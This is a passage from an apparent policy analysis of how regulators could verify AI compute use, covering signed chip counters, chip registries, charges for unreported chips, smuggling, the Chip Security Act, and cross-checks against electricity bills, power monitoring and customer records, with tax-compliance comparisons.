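A weakness in the signature scheme would affect every chip at once. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods, and they see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute, which rest on different mathematics.

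The 384-bit elliptic-curve keys that NVIDIA lists for device attestation are not among those newer standards. It is unclear from the statement whether the weaknesses affect them. If they did, C could work out the secret keys of all 100,000 chips without touching the chips. It might also be able to forge the manufacturer's signature on firmware. C could then install a version that undercounts, and the chips would accept it as genuine.

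A weak algorithm is harder to replace on a chip than on a website, where a software update is enough, because the chip's identity key is in fuses and the code that checks the first piece of firmware may be in permanent memory. In early December the US National Security Agency urged operators of sensitive government systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reports that the agency singled out firmware signatures and hardware "roots of trust", the built-in keys and code on which all later checks depend. These may be impossible to update after purchase, and the agency advises owners to plan to replace hardware where necessary. The warning also covers equipment that buyers are ordering now, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

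New firmware could perhaps keep some chips trustworthy by creating a post-quantum key inside the chip and having the old key sign it to show that it belongs there. This would have to happen before anyone could forge the old key's signatures, and it would not help if the chip's start-up code relied on the broken scheme.

Manufacturers could give future counters post-quantum signatures from the start. Each signature would take 4,627 bytes under the strongest version of NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, compared with 96 for a 384-bit elliptic-curve signature. C's 100,000 signatures would therefore grow from about 10 megabytes to 463, which a data center can send in seconds. The more serious problem is that the measured times for proving hidden signatures apply to the older schemes, and engineers would have to develop and test that step again for the new ones.

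### Digital tachographs

The European Union has two decades of experience with signed records from devices whose owners may want the records to be wrong. EU law limits how long lorry drivers may drive without rest. Since May 2006, new lorries have had to carry a digital tachograph, which records driving time, speed and distance. A sensor on the gearbox detects motion and sends a signal to a recording unit in the cab. The unit stores the data and signs it when an inspector or the company downloads it.

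Fraudsters mostly interfered with the motion sensor or its signal rather than the cryptography, so the unit recorded rest while the lorry was on the road and then signed that record. The equivalent attack on a chip would tamper with sensing and leave counting, storage and signing untouched.

The rate of manipulation is hard to estimate from roadside checks. Police tend to stop lorries they already suspect, so manipulated devices are likely to be more common among those they inspect than on the road as a whole. But police also miss the best-hidden manipulations, which lowers the measured rate. A compute regulator that audited only suspicious operators would have the same difficulty estimating how much use goes unreported.

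The EU responded mainly by giving tachographs more data to compare. Under rules adopted in 2009, new tachographs from October 2012 had to check the motion sensor against an independent source of data on the vehicle's movement, and the sensors had to resist or detect magnetic interference. "Smart" tachographs, compulsory in new lorries since June 2019, record the vehicle's position by satellite. They also let police read warnings from a passing lorry by radio and decide whether to stop it. The satellite signal could also be faked, so the version required since August 2023 is designed to check that the signal is authentic.

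The EU could also replace devices already in use. Lorries that cross borders had to switch to the newest tachograph by August 2025, even if their old one still worked. Smart tachographs also introduced newer cryptography, which would have been much harder if the keys had been built into the engine. But police can stop a lorry on a public road to check its tachograph, whereas a chip stays inside the operator's building.

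### Devices outside the chip

A regulator could attach a separate device to each server without changing the chips. The device might measure the electricity going into the server or the traffic on its network cables, and sign the readings with its own key.

Suppose a server with eight chips draws 10 kilowatts when busy and 3 when idle. In a 30-day month with 600 busy hours, it uses 6,360 kilowatt-hours. If C claimed only 200 busy hours, which would use 3,560 kilowatt-hours, the meter reading would make the understatement obvious. But the reading would be much the same whether the chips spent their busy hours on 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, even though the 8-bit work would involve twice as many operations.

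The main advantage of an external device is that it works with chips operators already own. A built-in counter needs at least new firmware and possibly a new generation of chips, which would take years to replace the old ones. An external device also reduces dependence on the chip maker. Its design can be simple enough for both sides of a treaty to inspect, and its keys could be held by a body that neither side controls. Technicians can also replace the device if its cryptography fails.

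An operator can bypass a separate metering device. C might run a second power cable to the server, or move chips to a server without a meter. Preventing this takes seals, cameras or site visits. C's 100,000 chips would also need 12,500 devices if each covered one server. Some operators would object to a foreign device on their network cables because it could be used for spying. A power meter reveals less, although detailed readings can still show when a large training run starts and stops.

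A built-in counter is much harder to separate from the work it measures. It moves with the chip, can distinguish one number format from another, and costs little per unit once designed. But the regulator has to trust the manufacturer's account of how it works, and a flaw discovered after the chip is sold may be impossible to fix.

The chip's counter and the power meter can be checked against each other, much as a tachograph's sensor is checked against a second source of motion data. To pass off 600 hours as 200, C would have to lower both readings by matching amounts in every server, which would be difficult because different parties made the two devices and hold their keys. The comparison would need some tolerance because power use varies with temperature and the type of work. C could underreport by a few percent within that margin, but it could not hide two-thirds of its use. It would do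 better to run the work on servers that have neither device.

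## Chips and hours left out of the report

An operator that can withhold some readings can lower its figure without tampering with its counters. Suppose C leaves 30,000 of its 100,000 chips out of the file it commits to. The other 70,000 each sign a reading of 600 hours, so C enters 42 million chip-hours instead of 60 million, and the published total falls from 225 million to 207 million. All of C's proofs still pass because the records it submits are genuine.

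C's report lacks completeness, the property that it includes every chip and every hour it should. A signature proves that a reading exists, but not that it is the only one. A shopkeeper can likewise give a tax inspector genuine invoices for only part of the year's sales, and the inspector can't tell from them that others are missing. To notice an omission, the regulator needs a list of what should be in the report, written by someone other than C.

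C could also leave out hours instead of chips. If all 100,000 chips reported but each omitted 180 of its hours, C's figure would again fall by 18 million chip-hours. Checking the records against a list of chips would not expose this, because every chip on the list would have a record.

### A registry of chips

A registry would list every chip's identity and the operator responsible for it. The manufacturer is best placed to make the first entry because it creates the chip's key and knows when the chip leaves the factory. If C made the entries, it could leave the same 30,000 chips out of both the registry and the report.

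No registry of this kind appears to exist for AI chips, so the case for one rests on reasoning from standard cryptography. The check is easy if the servers are allowed to know which chips C has. In the design where each chip signs a commitment to its count, the servers can see each chip's identity and compare the list with the registry to find the missing chips.

If the servers may not see C's list, the registry's keeper can give them a commitment to it. C then proves that its records match the list one for one. Write a1 to an for the identities on the list and b1 to bn for those in C's records. After C has committed to its records, the servers draw a random number r, and C proves that

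(r − a1) × (r − a2) × … × (r − an) = (r − b1) × (r − b2) × … × (r − bn)

If both sides contain the same identities, in any order, their products are equal for every r. Suppose instead that the list contains chips 3, 5 and 8, and C submits chip 5 twice in place of chip 8. At r = 10, the left side is 7 × 5 × 2 = 70 and the right side is 7 × 5 × 5 = 175. If the identities differ, the products can be equal for at most n values of r. For 100,000 chips and a prime close to 2^64, C's chance of passing with a wrong set is at most about 5 in 10^15. Computing the products takes about 200,000 multiplications, which adds little to the work of proving the signatures.

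This test makes the sorting proof unnecessary because the registry lists each identity only once. It also stops D from submitting readings from C's idle chips, because the registry assigns those chips to C. But someone has to hold the registry. If a state refused to show its registry to anyone, it could publish only a commitment to it, and nobody could check whether the registry was complete.

### Running totals and missing hours

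If each chip keeps a running total of its hours, C can delay reporting hours but can't easily leave them out for good. Suppose one of C's chips had a running total of 14,000 hours at the end of May. C withholds the June reading, and at the end of July the chip signs a reading of 15,200. The July report then covers all 1,200 hours run since the end of May, including the 600 from June.

A delay could still help C in a month when it would otherwise exceed a cap. The chip could prevent this by storing its total at the end of each month and numbering its records. If C submits record 14 and then record 16, the servers can detect that record 15 is missing. Each record could also include a hash of the previous record, which would stop C from supplying an altered record 15 later.

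The registry also needs a reading from the day a chip enters it and another from the day the chip leaves. Otherwise C could run the chip unrecorded before the first reading or after the last. A running total reveals missing hours only when C submits a later reading, so if C never submits another record from its 30,000 chips, the totals won't reveal the missing hours.

### A missing chip counts as fully used

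The regulator could remove C's incentive to leave out chips by counting each missing chip as if it had run for all 720 hours of a 30-day month. The table shows the result in millions of chip-hours.

| What C does with the 30,000 chips | From signed records | Charge for missing chips | C's figure | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports them | 60 | 0 | 60 | 225 |
| Omits them, with no charge | 42 | 0 | 42 | 207 |
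| Omits them and pays the charge | 42 | 21.6 | 63.6 | 228.6 |

C counts a missing chip as having run all 720 hours, so leaving out a chip that ran for h hours overstates C's figure by 720 − h hours, which is never negative. The 30,000 chips actually ran 18 million chip-hours, so leaving them out adds 3.6 million to the figure. An operator that wants a low figure therefore does best by reporting every registered chip. If C's list is hidden from the servers, C can fill each gap with an unsigned record whose count is fixed at 720, so that the product test still passes.

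The servers could publish the use they assume for missing chips separately from the signed use. The total would then be a range, from 207 million if the missing chips were idle to 228.6 million if they ran constantly. The true total, 225 million, falls in this range, as it always will if the registry is complete and the counters are accurate.

The nearest precedent for counting a chip that doesn't report as running comes from arms control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) notes that if a party refuses to cooperate with verification, others could presume a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The rule for chips is milder because it presumes only that the chip was running.

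Assuming that an unreported chip did as much as it could have is harsher if the report is in operations instead of hours, because the maximum is then a full month at peak speed. For a chip that ran 600 hours at 40% of its peak, that is three times its true use.

The rule also depends on operators wanting low figures. If future caps rose with past use, C could withhold the readings of 10,000 idle chips and add 7.2 million chip-hours to its record. To set those caps, the regulator would have to count missing chips as having run for zero hours.

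### Broken, sold, stored and moved chips

Chips also go missing for innocent reasons. Meta reported in 2024 that faulty GPUs interrupted its Llama 3 training run 148 times in 54 days, on 16,384 H100s. At that rate C would have about 500 faults a month, though many faulty chips work again after a restart. Even if all 500 chips failed permanently halfway through the month, after 300 hours of use each, the charge would exceed their true use by only 210,000 chip-hours, or 0.35% of C's figure.

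C would have more reason to complain if many chips failed together. Suppose a bad firmware update stops half of its chips from signing. The charge for those 50,000 chips is 36 million chip-hours instead of their true 30 million, and the published total rises to 231 million. Under a cap of 230 million, honest operators would appear to have broken the treaty. The regulator could reduce this risk by treating the charge as provisional. Once the chips could sign again, their stored month-end totals would replace it.

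A chip that never recovers can't supply a late reading. The regulator could not waive the charge just because C says a chip is broken, since C could then declare all 30,000 chips broken. It could instead require C to hand the broken chips to the manufacturer or an inspector, who would confirm their identities and remove them from the registry.

A sale requires a reading on the day of the handover and the buyer's signature. The chip stays on C's account until the buyer accepts responsibility, since otherwise C could "sell" chips to a company that exists only on paper. This gives C a reason to choose buyers who will register, but C could also face months of charges if an honest buyer goes bankrupt before signing.

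The charge overstates use most for chips in storage. According to Notebookcheck's *The GPU war is over*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, says the company has chips in inventory that it can't plug in. Chips without power can't sign readings, so the rule would charge 7.2 million chip-hours a month for 10,000 stored chips that did no work. Identical readings signed before and after storage would cancel the charge, but perhaps a year late.

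New chips could count as zero until someone activates them, provided they cannot run before then. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, intends to propose a similar lock. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), his bill would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and a system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. Whoever issued the licences could also withhold them. Baker and colleagues urge caution with verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

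When C moves a chip between its own halls, it has to update the registry entry only if the registry records location as well as identity and operator. A chip that moves into another country's scheme needs a handover reading, as a sold chip does. Without one, both regulators could count the same hours, or neither could count them because each assumes the other will.

### Declared and undeclared compute

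Baker and colleagues call a use of compute "declared" if the party itself reports it, preferably through technology that keeps the details confidential, as a private sum would. They argue that to rule out undeclared use, verifiers must account for the use of all known AI data centers and establish that nobody has secret data centers or large scattered collections of chips.

The registry and the charge for missing chips help with known data centers, but they can't reveal a secret hall of unregistered chips. They may even make such a hall more attractive, because an operator can no longer gain by omitting registered chips. C could report its registered chips accurately and still hide 24 million chip-hours a month in a hall of 40,000 unregistered ones.

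A hall of that size needs builders and technicians, some of whom may reveal it. Baker and colleagues propose finding hidden compute through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. They consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effect is unclear and depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. Their study covers thousands of chips running for several months, so it doesn't address smaller hidden projects.

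Regulators could also try to stop unlisted chips from accumulating. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes verifying compliance with rules on AI training through on-chip logs, records of training runs, and monitoring of the chip supply chain. The supply-chain monitoring is meant to prevent anyone from escaping detection by amassing a large stock of untracked chips. In principle, if factories shipped 500,000 chips in a quarter and the registry gained only 460,000, the regulator would know to look for the other 40,000.

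That comparison works only for chips that leave the factory after registration begins. For older chips, the regulator could start from the manufacturers' sales records, but many will have changed hands since they were sold. The problem shrinks as the total stock of chips grows. If the world's stock doubled every year and no chips were retired, the older chips would make up half of it after one year and a quarter after two.

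Chips from a supplier outside the scheme are a more lasting problem. A registry that included Nvidia but not Huawei would miss every Huawei chip, however long it ran. Companies such as Google design chips for their own data centers and may never sell the chips, so the regulator would have to get the count from the factory that makes them.

### Smuggled chips

In May 2025, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang told reporters there was "no evidence" of smuggling of the company's AI chips to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, he acknowledged that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

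In a 2025 working paper for the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If each chip ran for 600 hours a month, 10,000 chips would provide 6 million chip-hours a month, and 140,000 would provide 84 million. The larger figure is more than a third of the total in the four-operator example.

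Later criminal cases suggest the trade is large, but they don't establish its total size. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion of servers and advanced AI technology to China, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik. If each AI chip and its share of the server cost $50,000, that would be 50,000 chips, as many as operator D has. The charge is an allegation, and the $2.5 billion may include equipment without AI chips.

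If chips are registered at the factory, a smuggled chip is already on the list. Its last lawful owner can't produce a reading, so the rule assigns that owner 720 hours a month. The published total then includes those hours, although nobody knows who is using the chip. This gives exporters a reason to vet their customers, but it won't deter a shell company that intends to disappear.

### The Chip Security Act

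The Chip Security Act, a US bill against chip smuggling, would create something close to a partial registry. A bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced it in the House on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42–0 in March 2026, and senators later agreed to add a similar bill to the annual defence bill, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

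Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one needed to attach them to the defence bill. As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the bill's text, and the Act was not yet law.

Faisal says the Act would require the Commerce Department to ensure that someone tracks the location of exported advanced AI chips or monitors inventories of them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose writer disclaims any legal expertise, quotes the committee's version. That version gives the department up to a year to require a mechanism on exported chips that can verify whether someone has illegally diverted them. If the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be,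 the department must receive a report after a reasonable time for checks or repairs, which allows for innocent faults.

Rehman also points to a clause that would let the department record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip, but objects that the clause is optional. Even if the department used it fully, the record would leave out chips that stay in the United States and the number of hours each chip ran. A compute regulator would have to add domestic chips and signed counts of hours.

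The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives privately said the company could implement them. Newsroom America, citing *MIT Technology Review*, adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's recent decision to require its Fleet Intelligence software at some cloud companies abroad makes Foster's account more plausible, at least for location checks.

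Other industry groups object that tracking would damage trust in American products. According to Roll Call, they argued in a letter to congressional leaders that even the impression of growing government control over the technology does harm. If they are right, a registry that covered only American chips could drive some buyers to suppliers outside the registry.

### Microsoft's chip count

Without reports from manufacturers, a regulator might try to estimate how many chips each operator has. A dispute over Microsoft's fleet shows how far off such estimates could be. According to eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth*, the *Guardian* reported on 17 August 2026 that internal company documents put Microsoft's installed AI chips at about 2.2 million in mid-2026. The Russian technology site ServerNews gives outside estimates of about 4 million and 6.4 million from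 the same investigation.

Both estimates start from the power capacity of Microsoft's data centers. The higher one assumes 10 gigawatts, all of it for AI. The lower one assumes that Microsoft had 1.23 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2024 and has since added 5. Both imply about 1.56 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, so they differ only in how much capacity they attribute to AI. The internal count is 55% of the lower estimate and 34% of the higher one.

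Microsoft said the *Guardian*'s estimates were inaccurate and rested on wrong assumptions, but did not explain the error. The company does not publish its number of GPUs. Sources at Microsoft say the total has barely moved over the past year, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Is Significantly Behind Its Own Targets For AI Chip Deployment* (2026). ServerNews says the gap may exist because some data centers are not fully running, chips are waiting in warehouses, or the internal documents leave out sites that Microsoft operates for OpenAI.

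If the documents are complete, a registry based on the lower estimate would contain 1.8 million chips that Microsoft has not installed. The missing-chip rule would add about 1.3 billion chip-hours a month to the company's report, roughly doubling it if the real chips ran for 600 hours each. If the documents leave out whole sites, a registry copied from them would omit real chips, and the use of those chips would go unreported. The regulator couldn't tell from the two totals which mistake it was making.

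A registry therefore has to list individual chips, with identities that the manufacturer supplies and the operator confirms. Then a chip in a warehouse would appear as delivered but not activated, and a chip at an OpenAI site would appear under whichever company was responsible for it. Outside estimates could still prompt questions about a very large discrepancy, but an estimate that may be off by 1.8 million chips can't show that C has left out 30,000. These estimates also relied on how much power data centers could draw, whereas an electricity meter records how much they used.

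## Checks against electricity and customer records

A utility bills C for the electricity its site uses, and loses money if the reading is too low. The utility's record covers the same month and the same chips as C's report, so C's figure has to be consistent with a record C doesn't control. How much C can still misreport depends on how closely electricity use tracks chip use and on whether the utility would agree to lie.

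### C's electricity bill

Suppose, with invented round values, that a busy chip draws 1.0 kilowatt (kW) and an idle one 0.2, including the chip's share of cooling and other equipment. In the 720-hour month, C's 100,000 chips were busy for 60 million chip-hours and idle for the other 12 million, so the site used 62.4 gigawatt-hours (GWh):

60 million × 1.0 kW + 12 million × 0.2 kW = 62.4 GWh

If C enters 20 million, it implies that the chips were idle for 52 million chip-hours, and the bill should have been less than half as large:

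20 million × 1.0 kW + 52 million × 0.2 kW = 30.4 GWh

But a chip's power draw varies with its workload, so the regulator has to allow for busy chips that draw more than 1.0 kW. If a busy chip might draw 1.2 kW, C can explain the same bill with fewer busy hours. C can then report as few as 48 million busy hours, which still hides 12 million.

| Highest power the regulator allows for a busy chip | Lowest figure that fits 62.4 GWh | Chip-hours C can hide |
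|---|---|---|
| 1.0 kW | 60 million | None |
| 1.05 kW | 56.5 million | 3.5 million |
| 1.1 kW | 53.3 million | 6.7 million |
| 1.2 kW | 48 million | 12 million |
| 1.4 kW | 40 million | 20 million |

Twelve million chip-hours is a fifth of C's use. H100s running at 40% of peak speed would perform about 1.7 × 10^25 operations in that many chip-hours, enough to train a model above the EU's notification threshold in one month.

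With a stricter allowance, the regulator would reject honest reports. If it assumed exactly 1.0 kW and C's work drew 1.1 kW, the site would use 68.4 GWh. The regulator would then infer at least 67.5 million busy chip-hours and reject C's true figure of 60 million.

C can also widen the gap by using less electricity. If it ran its chips at 0.9 kW for the same 600 hours, its billed electricity would fall to 56.4 GWh and the lowest acceptable figure to 42 million, although the chips would probably do less work. If it kept them at 1.0 kW but switched them off when idle, the lowest acceptable figure would be 45.6 million.

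*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to computation in general. Every operation uses energy, so the total energy limits the total work. The paper uses a few physical ranges to derive a formula for a conservative upper bound on the covert compute consistent with a power record.

### Checking the bill without reading it

If the regulator read C's bill directly, it could estimate the figure the private sum is meant to hide. Anyone who knew C's number of chips and their typical power could do the same, so laws that make data centers disclose their electricity use may weaken the privacy of a compute report.

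The comparison can instead run on commitments. The utility puts the month's reading, E, into a Pedersen commitment, signs it and gives C the random number that opens it. C has already committed to its figure, x, and its number of chips, n. If a busy chip draws at most 1.2 kW and an idle one at most 0.2, the most electricity that C's figure can explain, in kilowatt-hours, is

1.2x + 0.2 × (720n − x) = x + 144n

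C therefore has to prove that

x + 144n − E ≥ 0

Anyone can compute the commitment to the left-hand side from the other three commitments, and C attaches a range proof. The result is 12 million with C's true figure, but an entry of 20 million makes it minus 28 million, so C can't produce the proof. The servers learn only whether C's figure is consistent with the bill.

The number of chips matters because idle chips can also account for electricity use. Each idle chip that C invents accounts for 144 kilowatt-hours a month, so C would have to invent about 194,000 of them to make the figure of 20 million consistent with its electricity use. A registry of chips would prevent this.

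### Generators and other loads

C can avoid the utility's meter by generating its own power. To pass with an entry of 20 million, it would have to keep 28 GWh off the bill, which means generating an average of 39 MW throughout the month. On-site generation at this scale is not unusual for AI data centers. xAI, for example, installed dozens of gas turbines at its data center in Memphis.

A generator leaves other evidence. A gas supplier has its own meter, and the regulator could add those readings to the comparison. To run on diesel, C would need roughly 7 million litres a month, or more than 200 tanker loads. Baker and colleagues suggest inspecting for unmetered backup generators and comparing the measured power with the site's cooling equipment, electrical equipment and heat.

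C could also leave all its electricity on the bill and attribute some of it to other uses. With the 1.2 kW allowance, every GWh that C can explain this way lets it omit another million chip-hours. If it claimed that a hall of ordinary servers used 10 GWh, it could enter 38 million chip-hours.

Meters closer to the chips leave less room for such claims. Baker and colleagues propose meters on the power distribution units that feed the servers. A few standard meters can cover a whole data center, but their readings include the power used by processors, network equipment and cooling. The verifier has to subtract each of these, which adds error. Measuring single chips precisely might require redesigning the server and installing thousands of sensors.

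Under a treaty, the verifier may not want to rely on a utility, because one that belongs to C's government, or depends on it for a licence, shares C's interest in a low figure. Baker and colleagues would borrow a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors read monitoring devices on site while the facility's owner supervises. The owner could also check a random sample of the devices for unauthorised functions.

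### From electricity to declared jobs

Baker and colleagues' "compute accounting" goes further than a check on chip-hours. The verifier estimates a data center's total compute use, then checks that the operator's declared jobs account for a high fraction of it. Baker and colleagues consider chip-hours comparatively easy to count because chip-hours leave physical traces. Operations are much harder to count, since a chip's utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%.

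One of Baker and colleagues' methods counts active chip-hours and assumes that the declared jobs ran efficiently. A training run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations takes 25 million chip-hours on H100s at 40% of peak speed. If the verifier assumes 50%, the run accounts for only 20 million, and the other 5 million look undeclared even though the operator hid nothing. Assuming 40% would clear this operator, but an operator that secretly reached 50% on the same run could hide 5 million chip-hours of other work. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help honest operators reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps for a fee, since the operators would save money.

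Another method multiplies the measured power at each moment by the operations the chip performs per unit of energy, and adds up the results over the month. But one power reading may fit several kinds of work. In an example from Baker and colleagues, one server's reading fits either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, while another's fits either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator runs the larger job on each server and declares the smaller one, so half the work goes unreported. The verifier could reject any declaration that assigns jobs to servers inefficiently, including the false one in this example.

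A third method matches each job to an expected physical signature, such as its pattern of power draw over time. An operator might be able to compress a job into fewer chip-hours while keeping the same signature. Baker and colleagues leave open how practical that would be.

All three methods have margins of error. Baker and colleagues conclude that sensors outside the chip suit agreements that can still work when a relatively small fraction of compute is undeclared. The acceptable fraction may shrink over time as the same AI capabilities come to require less compute.

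### Meters that take several readings a second

A monthly electricity bill can't show that compute use was reported under the wrong heading. If C reports 25 million hours of training as hours spent running finished models, its total is still correct and may match the bill. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that power monitoring alone also can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modelling. Some false claims would still look odd. Baker and colleagues, for example, would be suspicious of a major AI company that claimed to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations.

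Meters that take readings more often can detect more. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips calculate and exchange results in step, so the site's power rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks this rhythm as it drifts. On simulated power data, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that an operator had falsely declared as use of finished models, with false alarms in 1% of cases. It needs at least two readings a second, whereas billing meters typically record one every 15 minutes to an hour.

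Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways to hide the rhythm, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per step succeeded. In its strongest form, this hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the detection method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, the operator also needed 93% to 267% more compute to train a model equally well. If large runs behave the same way, an operator would need about two to four times as many chip-hours to hide a run, which would make it harder to fit the run within the margin of an electricity check.

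*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a check on the current supplied to a single GPU. A model trained on the current drawn while the chip is idle or doing permitted work flags any other pattern, so the verifier needs no examples of cheating. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short windows that contained prohibited training, including training hidden by five evasion strategies. When the operator alternated hidden training with permitted work, the model detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

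The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. A rate estimated from one alarm is unreliable, but if that rate held for all of C's 100,000 chips, the regulator would receive about 8 million false alarms a month. The regulator would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for patterns across many chips.

The check also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. If the recording leaves out idle time, the monitor raises alarms whenever the chip is idle, so the mistake is obvious. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor will treat training as normal. It can then miss hidden training without raising alarms on permitted work, so the verifier has no sign that anything is wrong. To prevent this, the verifier would need to control what the chips run during the recording.

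### Customers enter what they bought

When an operator rents out its chips, the customer has a record too. In double entry, the operator enters its sales, each customer enters its purchases, and the servers check that the totals match.

In a hypothetical case, C has 60 million chip-hours. It uses 20 million itself and rents out the other 40 million, 25 million to customer X and 15 million to customer Y. Each customer splits its purchases from C into two shares, one for each server. Each server subtracts its shares of the purchases from its share of C's sales to get a share of the difference, d.

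The servers could add these shares to find d, but they would then learn the size of any mismatch. Instead, they multiply d by a random number, r, that neither of them knows, using the method for multiplying hidden numbers from Prio's validity proofs. They reveal only

r × d (mod p)

If the totals match, the result is zero. If they don't, the result is almost certainly a random nonzero number, which reveals nothing about the size of the mismatch.

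| What C and its customers do (million chip-hours) | C's sales | Customers' purchases | C's own use | C's figure | Do sales match purchases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 40 | 40 | 20 | 60 | Yes |
| C understates its sales | 10 | 40 | 20 | 30 | No |
| C leaves out its own use | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | Yes |
| C and X both omit X's purchases | 15 | 15 | 20 | 35 | Yes |
| C does both of these | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 | Yes |

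The servers should run the comparison separately for each operator. If they compared only the totals for all four, C could understate its sales by 10 million and B could overstate its own by the same amount without changing the total. A customer could hide which operators it buys from by submitting an entry for every operator and entering zero for those it doesn't use.

Both sides also need to count the same thing. A customer that rents a chip for a month may pay for 720 hours and use 600, so billed hours can exceed actual use. A regulator is unlikely to make thousands of small customers report. It could require only that the sales C reports be at least as large as the purchases its large customers report, but C could then leave out its sales to everyone else.

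The larger weakness is that no customer records an operator's own use. C could enter its internal use as a sale to itself, but C would then write both records. According to Heim and colleagues, some leading AI firms run their own data centers or have exclusive partnerships with the companies that do. They argue that an AI company should not be able to escape oversight by classing its use as internal. But a rule against doing so would not create an independent record, so double entry is weakest at companies that train large models on their own chips. The electricity bill does cover internal use, so in the example C would have to enter at least 48 million even if C and X lied together.

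X may well have a reason to lie. If it is training a model close to a legal threshold, it wants a low figure as much as C does. The two could agree to omit 25 million chip-hours, and each would know that the other would lose as much if they were caught.

C and X would still have to account for the money. At a hypothetical price of $2 per chip-hour, X pays C $50 million a month, and X will want to deduct that cost from its taxable profit. Baker and colleagues list financial audits, which check whether an organisation's cash flows add up, among their supplementary checks. They note that companies can forge documents, but that this is harder if employees can report it through a whistleblower programme. C and X could also disguise the payment as the price of some other service, so that their accounts would balance even though the chip-hours were still unreported.

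### Third-party reports in income tax

Tax authorities have decades of experience with figures that a second party may or may not confirm. In the United States, employers report each worker's wages to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and usually withhold tax from them. A plumber who works alone reports most of the business's income without any such confirmation. The IRS's *Federal Tax Compliance Research* (2023) gives the share of income that taxpayers misreported in 2014–2016:

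| Type of income | Share misreported |
|---|---|
| Substantial third-party reporting and tax withheld, as with wages | 1% |
| Substantial third-party reporting, no tax withheld | 6% |
| Little or no third-party reporting | 55% |

A compute report checked against a bill or a customer's entry is most like the 6% case, because nobody withholds anything in advance. Six percent of C's true use would be 3.6 million chip-hours, and 55% would be 33 million. These figures give a sense of scale and are not predictions of what operators would do.

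The rates are estimates, because auditors miss some of what taxpayers hide. The IRS compares its auditors with one another and adds what it thinks the best of them would have found. This adjustment raised the estimated tax lost through individual underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, and from $34 billion to $80 billion for people who run a business alone, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. IRS officials told GAO that they don't know whether the adjustment is too high or too low. The audits are also old. In *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, Barry Johnson, who once helped to run the IRS's research division, reports that an update due in the fall of 2025 is still delayed and calls for its release.

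The American figures also don't show whether third-party reports make people honest or whether less honest people choose work without them. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, examined this question with the Danish tax authority. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of a representative sample of over 40,000 tax filers and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent randomly chosen people in both groups letters threatening an audit.

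Audited taxpayers had evaded tax on well under 1% of the income that third parties reported and on about 40% of the income they were responsible for reporting themselves. Whether a person had any self-reported income explained far more of the evasion than personal characteristics did. The year after an audit, people declared more self-reported income, but their third-party-reported income did not change, presumably because they had hidden almost none of it. Kleven and colleagues conclude that most Danes pay their taxes because they are unable to cheat, rather than unwilling.

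The experiment randomised audits and letters, not third-party reporting, so it can't fully separate the effect of a second record from other differences between wages and business income. But the gap is so large in both countries that a second record very probably accounts for much of it.

Companies that report compute may respond less than taxpayers do. An employer gives the tax authority an exact wage, whereas an electricity bill leaves C a range of 12 million chip-hours, and C can report the bottom of that range. Employers also want to report wages, because they can deduct them as a cost, while C and X may both want a low figure. A large operator can also move its activity out of view more easily than a worker can turn a salary into self-employed income. For example, C can buy a generator or move a training run from a rented cluster to its own.

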